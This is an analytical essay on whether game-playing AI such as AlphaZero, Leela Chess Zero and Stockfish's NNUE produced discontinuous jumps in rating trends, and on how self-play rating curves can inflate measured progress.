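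- **Opening book.** Against a Stockfish with a strong book, AlphaZero still won the match, but lost a substantial number of games with Black. It had no book and varied its opening moves at random to avoid repeating games, which cost it some of those losses.
- **Set openings.** AlphaZero won from each of the common human openings and from the openings of the 2016 TCEC final. Many of the TCEC openings favour one colour, and McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, notes that AlphaZero showed weakness when it had to play them with Black.
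- **Less time.** AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth.

The time handicap is the best answer to the complaint about hardware, because a critic who thinks the machines decided the match would have to argue that AlphaZero's was more than ten times too powerful. Silver and colleagues compare one of its TPUs, at least when running a trained network, to a Titan V, a graphics card anyone could buy. Matthew Lai, a member of the DeepMind team who posts as matthewlai (2018), explained in *Alphazero news* that the machine's 44 CPU cores, which looked like a further advantage, simply came with it.

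DeepMind ran all of AlphaZero's games itself and published only 210 games from the main match and the match with TCEC openings. Outsiders could study those games but couldn't play against AlphaZero, because DeepMind never released it.

### How large the jump was in chess and shogi

The first match suggests a lead of 100 points over a year-old version. The best chess engines gained 41 points a year on equal hardware, so 100 points equal 2.4 years of progress, or a jump of 1.4 years after subtracting the year that had passed. The later tests suggest a lead of about 52 points over a version that was then new, which is a jump of 1.3 years. At the Swedish list's rate of 54 points a year, which includes faster computers, both jumps fall to about one year. Neither rate fits perfectly, because AlphaZero ran on a kind of hardware that earlier engines had never used, but all four results are far below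 AI Impacts' threshold of ten years.

AlphaZero's lead looks larger when measured in thinking time. It would have matched Stockfish 8 with somewhere between a tenth and a thirtieth of Stockfish's thinking time. In Hippke's test of two Stockfish versions, a factor of 32 made up for about eight years of progress, so this handicap corresponds to five to eight years. The comparison is rough, since Hippke used fast games on one kind of processor. If AlphaZero's machine was really four times as powerful as Stockfish's, the lead shrinks to between two and five years.

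Draws account for much of the difference between the two measures, because with three hours per side even a large difference in computing produces few decisive games. Cutting AlphaZero's time by a factor of 10 to 30, or 3.3 to 4.9 halvings, cancelled a lead of only 52 points. Each halving was therefore worth 11 to 16 points on average, compared with the usual 70 or so for a doubling of speed.

Draws also exaggerate the contrast between chess and shogi. In the 2018 tests, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a gap of at least 406 rating points and nearly eight times the gap in chess. But in games that had a winner, AlphaZero was no more dominant in shogi. It won about 26 games for every loss in the long chess match, and about 11 for every loss in shogi in 2017. The handicap games give a better comparison. AlphaZero won 46% of its shogi games with a hundredth of Elmo's time, so the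 two were nearly even when AlphaZero's time was halved about 6.6 times relative to Elmo's. By this measure, AlphaZero's lead in shogi was about 1.3 to 2 times as large as its lead in chess.

The remaining difference fits the history of the two games. Chess engines had beaten the human world champion 20 years earlier and had kept improving, while shogi engines had only recently beaten human champions. People had worked even less on Go programs, and in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano gave this as the reason for the programs' rapid progress. In the 2017 experiment, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training, and AlphaGo Lee was already rated 1,810 points above Crazy Stone. The 70-point gap in the Go match is small only because the opponent, AlphaGo Zero, used nearly the same method.

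The jump in Go might also have been larger because the game suits the method. Silver and colleagues note that Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board, which matches the way their type of network processes an image. Chess and shogi fit the network poorly because pieces can cross the whole board and some rules apply only on certain ranks. Since both games fit poorly, this explanation can't account for the difference between them.

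### Leela Chess Zero as an independent test

Romstad had suggested in December 2017 that volunteers might be able to build an open-source program like AlphaZero by pooling their computers. Gary Linscott, another Stockfish developer, was soon leading such a project, Leela Chess Zero, which he adapted from the Go program Leela Zero. Its first version appeared on 9 January 2018, about a month after DeepMind's first chess results. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) describes both Leela programs as distributed efforts to reproduce AlphaZero.

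Leela could enter public tournaments, where the organisers set the conditions. In TCEC, the organisers provide the hardware and the openings. Engines work their way up through divisions, and the top two in the highest division play a 100-game final. In season 14, Leela climbed from the third division to the final and lost by one point. It won its first title the following season.

| Season | Dates | Final | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
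|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Nov 2018 – Feb 2019 | Stockfish 50.5, Leela 49.5 | 9, 81, 10 |
| 15 | Mar – May 2019 | Leela 53.5, Stockfish 46.5 | 14, 79, 7 |
| 16 | Jul – Oct 2019 | Stockfish 54.5, AllieStein 45.5 | not in the final |
| 17 | Jan – Apr 2020 | Leela 52.5, Stockfish 47.5 | 17, 71, 12 |
| 18 | May – Jul 2020 | Stockfish 53.5, Leela 46.5 | 16, 61, 23 |
| 19 | Aug – Oct 2020 | Stockfish 54.5, Leela 45.5 | 9, 73, 18 |

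AllieStein, the runner-up in season 16, was another neural-network engine based on AlphaZero's ideas.

Leela's first title is weak evidence that it was the stronger engine. Its score of 53.5% gives a lead of 24 Elo points, with a 95% range from 7 points behind to 56 ahead. *TCEC15* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019) combines the first two finals into a score of 103 to 97 for Leela, which suggests a lead of only 10 Elo points. In *The TCEC15 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler judged the result fair partly because Stockfish seemed to be defending more often. Over all five finals between the two engines, Leela scored 247.5 out of 500, almost half. Both engines kept changing, so this total doesn't measure any one version.

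The finals confirm that AlphaZero's method could reach the top level of chess without DeepMind's code, its staff or 5,000 of its TPUs. They also tested the method against a newer Stockfish than the version 8 that AlphaZero beat. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 15* page, Leela's opponent in the 2019 final was a Stockfish build whose number dates it to 9 May of that year, about two and a half years after version 8. At its usual rate of 47 points a year, Stockfish would have gained nearly 120 points in that time, more than AlphaZero's lead in either match. A program on a par with the newer Stockfish had therefore probably reached AlphaZero's level, although the figure of 47 comes from faster games, which magnify rating gaps.

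TCEC did not settle the question of hardware. For season 17, the organisers gave engines that run on ordinary processors 88 cores, twice as many as before, and gave neural-network engines four graphics cards. Neither team chose this hardware, but the matches were so close that a different choice could easily have changed the winner.

Leela also shows that a new method can take a long time to appear in public results. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, while Leela took about 16 months from its first release to win a title. Stockfish kept improving during that time, and by the final of season 19 its developers had added a neural network.

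### Checking a claim: AlphaZero in Go

The same checks apply to any new claim about a self-play system. For example, AlphaZero's Go match drew fewer objections than its chess match, but it supports a weaker claim. DeepMind's paper *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) described AlphaGo Zero as the strongest known Go player and reported that AlphaZero won 61% of the games against it.

| Question | AlphaZero's Go match |
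|---|---|
| Was the opponent the strongest version? | No. It had 700,000 training steps, and DeepMind had trained another version for 3.1 million. |
| Was the hardware comparable? | Yes. Each program used four TPUs of the same generation. |
| Did the time limit suit both sides? | Yes. Both use the same kind of search. |
| Were there enough games? | Barely in 2017, when 60 wins in 100 left a range of 3 to 144 points. |
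| Had both sides had similar training? | Only in the number of steps. In 2017 AlphaZero learned from 21 million games and AlphaGo Zero from 4.9 million, though AlphaGo Zero used each position in eight symmetrical forms. |
| Did an outside engine take part? | No. DeepMind built both programs, and gaps between related programs tend to be too large. |
| How much earlier progress does the gap equal? | About four months, at 200 points a year. |

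The match supports the 2018 paper's narrower conclusion that a general program could play as well as one that exploited the symmetry of the Go board. It doesn't show that AlphaZero was stronger than the fully trained AlphaGo Zero, whose rating is the basis for the largest estimates of the jump in Go.

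## What neural networks did to the chess trend

AlphaZero never appeared on the public chess lists. Neural networks reached those lists through Leela and then, from August 2020, through Stockfish. In the 2021 discussion between Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky guessed that the chess curve would show a small jump for Deep Blue, then a plateau, then a jump for the "Alpha series". Christiano thought that the last point on the Swedish list came from the first version of neural evaluation, and he wanted one more point, from after the networks had been refined, before judging their effect. Five more years of releases now provide that later data.

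### A neural network for ordinary processors

Stockfish's network is an NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" with its initials reversed. Yu Nasu and other Japanese programmers developed the design for shogi engines, and volunteers ported it to Stockfish. The network replaces only the evaluation function, so Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search.

Each input to the first version stood for one fact about a king and another piece, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f6". There were 41,024 possible inputs for each side, and each active input added its own 256 weights to 256 running totals. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, that makes about 10.5 million weights. But a position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 inputs are active at once for each side, and a move changes very few of them. If the knight goes from f6 to d5, the engine subtracts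 the 256 weights for f6 and adds the 256 for d5, once from each side's point of view. It has to rebuild a side's totals only when that side's king moves. The remaining layers are small and quick to compute.

This suits alpha-beta search, which goes from one position to the next by making or taking back a single move. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish with the network could still examine more than 50 million positions per second, about half its former speed.

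Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* gives the first large tests of the network against the old hand-written evaluation, with the rest of the engine unchanged:

| Test | Games | Wins per loss | Draws | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds per side, 1 thread | 60,000 | 2.8 | 45% | 93 points |
| 20 seconds per side, 8 threads | 40,000 | 4.8 | 61% | 89 points |

Halving an engine's speed usually lowers its rating by about 70 points. The network added 93 points even though it halved the speed, so the gain would have been roughly 160 if both versions had searched the same number of positions.

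The first NNUE networks were trained differently from AlphaZero. They learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's own search, at moderate depth, had given to millions of positions, rather than learning from the results of self-play alone. This gave the network some of the benefit of looking ahead in a single quick estimate. Stockfish 14, in 2021, added billions of positions evaluated by Leela. Stockfish 18 used over 100 billion, and for version 19 the Stockfish team used a strong Leela network to rescore all of its training positions, by then hundreds of billions. Some of AlphaZero's method has therefore entered the chess record indirectly, through the Leela evaluations used to train Stockfish's much smaller network.

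### How Fishtest decides what to keep

Fishtest, the system Stockfish's developers use to test every proposed change, started in early 2013. Volunteers' computers play the changed engine against the current one. For version 15, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200, and the volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year.

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test because a fixed number of games would waste most of that effort on changes that are obviously bad after a few thousand. The developers choose two hypotheses, for example that a change is worth 0 points or that it is worth 2. As games come in, Fishtest computes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. It accepts the change when this number reaches 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. Since 2.94 is the logarithm of 95/5,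 each kind of error has a probability of about 5% when the corresponding hypothesis is true.

A good approximation is

log-likelihood ratio ≈ n(s₁ − s₀)(2s − s₀ − s₁) / 2v

where n is the number of game pairs, s is the average score, v is the variance of the pairs' average scores, and s₀ and s₁ are the scores that the two hypotheses predict.

The forum thread *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817)* reproduces an August 2020 test of a change that made Stockfish use the network only when material was fairly balanced and the faster old evaluation otherwise. The hypotheses were −0.5 and +1.5 points, or expected scores of 0.4993 and 0.5022. After 1,584 pairs, the average score was 0.5253 and the variance 0.0375. The formula gives 2.99, close to the 2.95 that Fishtest computed. The change passed after 3,168 games, with a measured gain of 17.6 points, far above either hypothesis.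 A code clean-up listed in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250112-2011* (2025) needed 285,760 games to show that it probably did no harm.

The stopping rule works well for deciding whether to accept a change, but it gives poor estimates of how much the change gained. A test that stops as soon as the results look convincing tends to stop on a lucky run, so adding up the gains of accepted changes would overstate progress. The useful figures therefore come from separate regression tests, which play a fixed number of games (40,000 in August 2020) against an earlier release.

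### Stockfish's gains by release

The Computer Chess Index (2026) provides a check on the project's figures. It rates every version from 8 to 18 on the same model of Intel processor, with balanced openings. Each row of the table shows the gain over the release in the row above, except the first, which shows version 10's gain over version 8.

| Version | Date | Project's figure | Index, 8 seconds per side | Index, 144 seconds per side |
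|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nov 2018 | about 100 | 97 | 84 |
| 11 | Jan 2020 | 50 | 29 | 47 |
| **12 (first with NNUE)** | Sep 2020 | about 130 | 168 | 90 |
| 13 | Feb 2021 | at least 35 | 37 | 10 |
| 14 | Jul 2021 | not given | 46 | 23 |
| 15 | Apr 2022 | 36 | 52 | 36 |
| 16 | Jun 2023 | up to 50 | 54 | 22 |
| 17 | Sep 2024 | up to 46 | 7 | 17 |
| 18 | Jan 2026 | up to 46 | 31 | 27 |
| 19 | Sep 2026 | up to 44 | – | – |

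The first figure follows from the Stockfish team's statement that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero beat. The figure for version 12 is the estimate Doggers gives in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

Version 12 stands out in every column, but the trend after it is less clear. On the project's figures, Stockfish gained up to 186 points between versions 15 and 19, or about 42 a year, close to the 47 a year between versions 8 and 11. The Index, however, shows a marked slowdown after 2021. The project also changed its test openings during this period. *Stockfish 15 is ready* (Karaman, 2022) reports a test of version 15 with balanced openings, whereas later tests start from positions that clearly favour White, which widens the rating gaps between versions.

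### The size of the jump in years

The Index keeps its openings and hardware constant, so it is the better basis for AI Impacts' formula. The next table uses the gain from version 8 to version 11 as the trend. It uses version 14.1, from October 2021, as Christiano's extra point because by then the developers had enlarged and redesigned the network and trained it on Leela's data.

| | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 144 seconds |
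|---|---|---|---|
| Trend before NNUE, points a year | 39 | 32 | 41 |
| Jump at version 12, years | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Lead over the old trend at version 14.1, years | 5.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Gain since version 14.1, points a year | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Lead over the old trend at version 18, years | 4.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The first network put Stockfish about two to four years ahead of its trend, and refinements raised that to between two and six. Christiano was right to wait, since the refinements added almost as much as the first network did. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Nasu suggested in 2020 that three more techniques from shogi might add another 100 to 200 points. At the fastest time limit, Stockfish gained 122 points by version 14.1, though not necessarily from those techniques.

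For about a year, the rate of gain was two or three times what it had been. By January 2026 Stockfish had lost part of its lead over the earlier trend, and at the slowest time limit it was half a year behind that trend. These figures are imprecise. The Index rates version 10 slightly below version 9 at 144 seconds, which is probably noise, and an error of 20 points at either end of the earlier trend would change its slope by about 6 points a year.

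The choice of earlier trend matters more. In 140 games run by NextChessMove (2020), a Stockfish build from January 2013 was 311 points (±60) below version 7. Version 7 appeared three years later, so Stockfish was then gaining around 100 points a year in games against itself. Measured against that rate, version 12's 130 points are a jump of about seven months. Those three years were also the first three of Fishtest, a better way of testing small changes, which may have steepened the chess trend as much as the neural network did, and for longer.

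None of these estimates comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

### What the older rating lists show

The jump is hard to see on the lists that cover many engines. When Schröder posted a chart of progress from 2006 to 2021, one forum member called the line almost straight and found it "very weird" that NNUE made no visible difference. A step of about 100 points doesn't stand out on a chart of fifteen years of steady gains.

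The top engine on the Swedish (SSDF) list was rated 3,366 in 2016. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), Leela led with 3,575, one point ahead of Stockfish 15. The top rating therefore rose by 35 points a year, compared with 44 a year between 2002 and 2016, even though the SSDF figures also include any gain from faster test machines. The list is also too coarse to separate recent versions. It rated Stockfish 13 and 15 equally and version 14 lower by 17 points, which is within the margin of error with 480 games per engine. In the Stockfish project's own tests, version 14 won four times as many game pairs as it lost against version 13.

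CCRL and CEGT are more current, but the ratings of their latest published leaders do not continue the 2018 figures. CCRL used to define its time limits by an Athlon processor and now uses an Intel i7-4770K (CCRL, 2026). Its May 2026 blitz list has Stockfish 17.1 on top at 3,792, running on eight processors. In *CEGT*, Schüle (2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 3,612 on one processor. These ratings come from different pools, so the 180-point gap does not measure the difference in strength between the two versions.

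The top of CEGT's rating list has become crowded. In February 2026, Stockfish 18 was fourth and an engine called Tarnished was 39th, only 46 points lower.

### Engine chess in 2026

Stockfish is still the strongest engine on ordinary processors, but its lead is modest. In 27,000 fast games that Schröder reports in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, the independent engines Reckless and PlentyChess scored 45.5% and 43.9% against version 18, which puts them about 31 and 43 rating points behind. Stockfish 15, the leader of 2022, scored 37.1%. Other engines had begun to adopt NNUE within about a year of Stockfish 12, and the results suggest that the method spread quickly. In *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, Stockfish 13 scored 74% against an early version of the engine Caissa and 34% against a later one. In Fischer random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions,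 Torch led the November 2025 list (CCRL, 2025).

Stockfish has also dominated TCEC since it added the network. It won the finals of seasons 19, 20 and 21, and during the season 22 final its developers reported 16 game pairs won and none lost. By September 2024 it had won the main league nine times in a row, according to the Stockfish team. Leela was its opponent in most finals up to 2023.

Leela's developers have moved from convolutional networks, the kind AlphaZero used, to transformers, the design behind large language models. In *Lc0*, mattblachess reports that one of the older networks won 13 games and lost 22 in a 100-game match against Stockfish 14 on a single core, which puts it about 30 rating points behind. The gap for the newer networks still depends on the hardware each side gets, but Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, ranks Leela as the next engine after Stockfish.

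### Slower progress or a compressed scale

Draws now limit what any test between top engines can show. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, runs games of 30 minutes per side from openings chosen to favour White. Even so, 63.4% of 27,000 games ended in draws. Black won 40 games, or 0.1%, and White won the rest. An engine that won every game with White and drew every game with Black would score 75%, a lead of 191 Elo points. No engine, however strong, could score much higher under these conditions.

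The effect on measured progress is large. The next table gives several estimates of how much Stockfish gained between version 15, in April 2022, and mid-2025. The first three use version 17.1. The others come from a single 488-game run by NextChessMove with a September 2025 build. That build is a fair substitute because Uski found no measurable gain from March to August 2025 in *Stockfish 5 months progress?*.

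| Test | Gain since version 15 |
|---|---|
| Index, 60 seconds, balanced openings | 22 |
| Index, 144 seconds, balanced openings | 47 |
| Index, 8 seconds, balanced openings | 63 |
| NextChessMove, 30 seconds and 8 threads, unbalanced openings | 114 |
| The same games, scored as pairs | 254 |

In the last row, the newer build won 156 pairs of games, drew 84 and lost 4. Its advantage looks much smaller when games are counted singly, because of draws and the games that each side wins with White. The pair figure isn't the "true" gain and can't be compared with the older trend of 32 to 41 points a year, but an engine that had nearly stopped improving would be unlikely to produce it.

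Fishtest also reports a normalized Elo, which divides the lead by the spread of the results:

normalized Elo = 347 × (s − 0.5) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation per game, estimated from game pairs. When draws become more common, the lead and the spread both shrink, so the ratio holds up better. In the eight-thread test of August 2020, the first network gained 89 ordinary points, and its published results work out to 156 normalized ones. A build of November 2025 gained 42 ordinary points and 103 normalized points over version 17, in the test that Jouni (2025) quotes in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*. Fifteen months of later work therefore look like less than half of NNUE's first gain on the ordinary scale and two thirds of it on the normalized one. Unbalanced openings help the later figure, so the real ratio may be lower.

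Progress can also be measured in thinking time, which draws affect much less. Hippke's 32-fold gap between Stockfish 3 and version 13 equals 0.6 doublings a year. The Stockfish team says version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. Those versions are 3.2 years apart, which gives 0.8 doublings a year. Pohl's ratings allow a rougher check up to September 2026. Version 19 is 94 points above version 16, and Pohl (2025) found that 30% more time was worth 20 points to Torch, or about 53 points per doubling. At that rate, the 94 points equal 1.8 doublings in 3.2 years, or just under 0.6 a year. That is probably an underestimate, because Pohl tested Torch in three-minute games, and a doubling is usually worth less in long games.

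By this measure, Stockfish has improved about as fast since 2021 as it did before, and most of the slowdown on the balanced lists comes from the rating scale. The early rate of 0.6 includes the gain from NNUE itself, so the rate without it was lower, and a modest lasting increase in slope is still possible. Ratings alone can't show whether there was one, because draws hide slower or faster progress today and were already more common in 2020 than in 2013.

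## Reading the rating curve of a self-play training run

Stockfish's record and DeepMind's graph of AlphaGo Zero both show Elo ratings rising over time. The points in Stockfish's record are finished engines, months or years apart, while those in the AlphaGo Zero graph are unfinished versions of a single program, plotted over hours and days of training.

### AlphaGo Zero's climb

Silver and colleagues published two such curves, one from a three-day run and one from a 40-day run. Three hours into the shorter run, the program played like a beginner focused on capturing stones. After 36 hours it passed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. The longer run used a network twice as deep and produced the version rated 5,185. In its announcement, DeepMind (2017) drew dashed lines across the 40-day graph to mark the levels of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master.

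The final rating of 5,185 comes from a separate tournament, not from the curve. DeepMind computed the curve from games between versions of the program at 0.4 seconds per move. The tournament used five seconds per move and also included the earlier versions of AlphaGo and older programs such as Crazy Stone.

DeepMind also entered AlphaGo Zero's network in that tournament without search, playing its most probable move each turn. It earned 3,055, close to AlphaGo Fan's 3,144. Search added 2,130 points, bringing the rating to 5,185. In training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds allowed perhaps 10,000 to 20,000, and each tenfold increase in search added roughly 500 points on average. A rating like 5,185 therefore depends on the search and the time limit as well as the network.

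In a historical record, a whole training run counts as one entry, with the program's final rating and the date when it was ready. A new run of the same method would start from random moves and climb through the same ratings again, so comparing the curve with the old trend in Go gives absurd results. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to passing AlphaGo Lee in a day and a half, while AlphaGo Lee's lead of 1,810 points over Crazy Stone alone equals about nine years of progress at 200 points a year.

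The time axis also leaves out the preparation. DeepMind tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. With more machines, the same method would reach the same rating in fewer days.

### How a chain of small wins inflates a rating

Suppose a program goes through ten updates, and each new version scores 55% against the one before. A 55% score corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 Elo points, so the ten steps add up to about 350. The last version should then score 88% against the first. If it scores only 75% when testers play that match, the measured gap is 191 points, and the sum of the ten steps is nearly twice that.

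One likely cause is that each version trains against its closest relative, so it may learn to exploit mistakes that other opponents don't make. A contributor to the forum thread *LZ's progression* (2018), about the open-source Go program Leela Zero, wrote that adding up self-play rating differences always gives a total that is too high. The contributor wasn't sure whether this came from adding many small differences or from the narrow choice of opponents.

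Selecting winners adds another bias. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new version played 400 games against the current best after every 1,000 training steps, and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. A new version exactly as strong as the old one would still pass about one test in 50 by luck. Its average score in the tests it passed would be 56%, which looks like a gain of about 40 points. Unlucky versions never enter the chain, so their errors can't cancel those of the lucky ones.

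The three-day run had 700,000 training steps, enough for 700 such tests. If no version had been any better than the last, about 14 would still have passed, and a chain of their results would have risen by almost 600 points. DeepMind computed its curve from evaluation games between different versions, which need not have formed such a chain, so this figure illustrates how large such an error could be but doesn't establish one in AlphaGo Zero's rating. *LZ's progression* gives an extreme example, in which a bug makes every network play at random. The graph would still climb, but the latest network would do no better against the first.

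Games against a fixed opponent can show that a self-play rating is inflated. The thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* gives an example with ELF, a separate program modelled on AlphaZero. ELF scored 85% against a Leela Zero version rated 11,300, which put ELF at 11,600. A few versions later, the chain of 55% wins had taken Leela Zero to 11,530. ELF should then have scored 60%, but it scored 80%, which implies a gap of about 240 points instead of 70. Measured against ELF, Leela Zero had gained about 60 points, while its self-play rating had risen by 230. The contributor rounded some of these numbers for illustration, so they don't give a reliable rate of inflation.

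Ellis and MathAndreas (2018), in a discussion group for Leela Chess Zero, put more weight on random error, which builds up when each network plays only the one before it. MathAndreas wanted to test every network against a fixed one of known strength, and estimated that self-play had inflated Leela Zero's ratings by a factor of about three. Random error can't explain that much inflation. MathAndreas counts 189 networks in Leela Zero's first year. If each test had 400 games, a chain of that length would have a standard error of about 240 points, while steps of 35 points would add up to more than 6,500. Only a bias that repeats from step to step could inflate such a total threefold.

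### Recalibrating the ratings in Go

SAI is a Go program based on Leela Zero. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) accepts that Leela Zero's ratings were inflated, but notes that tests against fixed opponents and much older networks showed real improvement. The SAI team looked for better ways to rate a training run, and for a seven-by-seven board they rated new networks by their results against a panel of 15 fixed ones.

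In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) connected about 1,000 networks through 13,000 pairings on a nine-by-nine board. Each network played others up to 12 generations away, and many also played a panel or networks from a separate training run. The last networks of one run still seemed overrated, possibly because networks at the end of a run play mostly weaker opponents.

Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) measured the inflation directly in *Leela Zero Score*. They trained a nine-by-nine Go program to maximise its margin of victory instead of its chance of winning. A new network replaced the best one if it won at least 55% of 400 games, and the team chained the match results into a rating that started at zero for random play and reached 4,720. They then played a selection of these networks against SAI networks, which are rated on a scale with the same zero. The best network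 scored 48% against an SAI network rated about 3,000, which put it more than a third below its original rating. It also lost to a strong amateur by 14 games to one.

The chained rating also rose by 146 points late in the run, between generations 52 and 56, after the team had enlarged the network for the last time. But on the recalibrated curve, Pasqualini and colleagues found no relevant improvement from the larger network.

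SAI's scale seems stretched too, despite its many pairings. The table converts the best network's scores against four SAI networks into ratings.

| SAI opponent's approximate rating | Score of the best network | Rating that the score implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.5% | 2,727 |
| 2,500 | 92.5% | 2,936 |
| 3,000 | 48% | 2,986 |
| 3,500 | 15.5% | 3,205 |

The scores against this outsider put the weakest and strongest SAI networks 1,022 points apart, about two thirds of the 1,500 on SAI's own scale. If SAI's ratings predicted these results, the last column would show about the same number four times. Kaufman found the same proportion when he tested chess engines against Leela Chess Zero. The SAI result comes from one unusual opponent, and the 98.5% depends on very few losses, but it gives some support for shrinking AlphaGo Zero's lead by a similar proportion when estimating the jump in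 Go.

### A rising rating in Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple calculation gives the right move in every position, so researchers can compare a program's moves with the correct ones as well as test it against other versions of itself. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards with five, six and seven heaps. They rated each new version from games against all its predecessors, which avoids a chain of ratings where each version is compared only with the one before. They warned that such ratings are valid only within the pool of programs that played each other.

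The ratings generally rose during training, although on seven heaps the rating stalled after about 420 rounds. The networks' knowledge of the game differed far more:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy in telling won positions from lost ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

In seven-heap Nim, the policy network was also hardly better than random at finding the right move. With 100 search simulations per move, the program could still beat its earlier versions, because those versions were even worse. Nim is unusually hard for neural networks because the right move can depend on every counter on the board. The same failure is less likely in Go or chess, but a self-play rating alone couldn't rule it out.

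### Jones's experiments with Hex

Jones avoided much of this uncertainty by choosing a game with a perfect player. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions during training and played 1,024 games between each pair of versions on the same board. His best programs matched MoHex, the perfect player rated zero on his scale.

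For each board, Jones took the best rating reached with each amount of training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. At first, more compute makes no difference and the programs play at random. Then the rating rises in a straight line for every tenfold increase in compute, until it levels off at perfect play. On the rising part,

rating = 510 × log₁₀(training compute) − 430 × board width − 4,400

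Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 500 points. Each extra row and column on the board lowers the rating by 430 points, and making up the difference takes about seven times as much compute (10^(430/510)). The pattern was regular enough for Jones to predict results on large boards from those on small ones, and the predictions improved as he included more board sizes.

At 500 points per tenfold increase, a program with twice its opponent's compute leads by 150 points and should win 70% of the games. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it to a lottery. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. He suggests that training may build up a stock of strategies in proportion to compute, but admits that the match may be a coincidence.

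Jones also varied the amount of search during play, from one position per move to 512. On the nine-by-nine board, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength. A program that needed to search 64 positions per move would need only about four after ten times the training, and no search after about 34 times. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. He explains the result by saying that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

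Jones found no sudden spikes in performance as compute increased, though he thought this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) tested AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles on a board with rotating quarters. Bradley–Terry playing strength grew as a power of compute, with nearly the same exponent in both games. This is the same law in another form, because a rating is a logarithm of strength. In Jones's experiments, 500 points per tenfold increase in compute correspond to an exponent of 500/400, or 1.25.

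Neumann and Gros also found that larger networks learned more from the same number of games. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), scaling laws let developers work out the best network size for a given budget before training starts. All these results come from small games, and most of the opponents were related to the program being rated. The regular shape of the curves is therefore better established than the number of rating points gained per tenfold increase.

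### Smooth in compute, sudden on the calendar

A rating can rise smoothly with compute and still jump from one year to the next. Suppose every program in some game uses the same method and gains 500 points from ten times the training compute. The leading project doubles its compute each year until a richer one arrives:

| Year | Training compute of the best program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
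| 2 | 2 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2,800 |

The 1,500-point rise in year 4 would have taken ten years at the earlier rate, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of nine years. On a graph of rating against the logarithm of compute, all four points lie on one straight line. Someone who knew the line could have predicted the rating that 4,000 units of compute would produce, but not that anyone would pay for that much compute.

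This can't fully explain the jump in Go, even given DeepMind's spending. Crazy Stone wasn't a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, so the two don't lie on a single trend line. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 while using four TPUs to AlphaGo Lee's 48. That score alone shows a rating gap of at least 600 points.

An experiment by Silver and colleagues suggests that better design explains much of AlphaGo Zero's final lead of 1,446 points over AlphaGo Lee. They trained four networks on the same set of self-play games, so that only the design differed. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one, which has shortcuts between its layers, added over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. These gains didn't require more self-play games, though they may be inflated because the players in the test were closely related.

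### QZero and AlphaGo's published ratings

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, January 2026) claims a level comparable to AlphaGo's after five months of training on seven graphics cards. The program, QZero, uses no tree search in training. One network estimates how good each possible move is, and it learns from a store of up to 300 million past moves. The network has to start by learning from the final results of games. Three attempts without this stage failed, and three with it succeeded.

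QZero played people on an online Go platform, also without search, and settled at 5 dan. Liu and Wang convert this rank to a rating of 2,000 to 2,100, and compare it with about 2,200 for AlphaGo without search and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network alone. Even by their figures, QZero is comparable only to AlphaGo without search. The complete AlphaGo program was rated 2,890 on one machine, and the version that played Fan Hui was rated 3,144.

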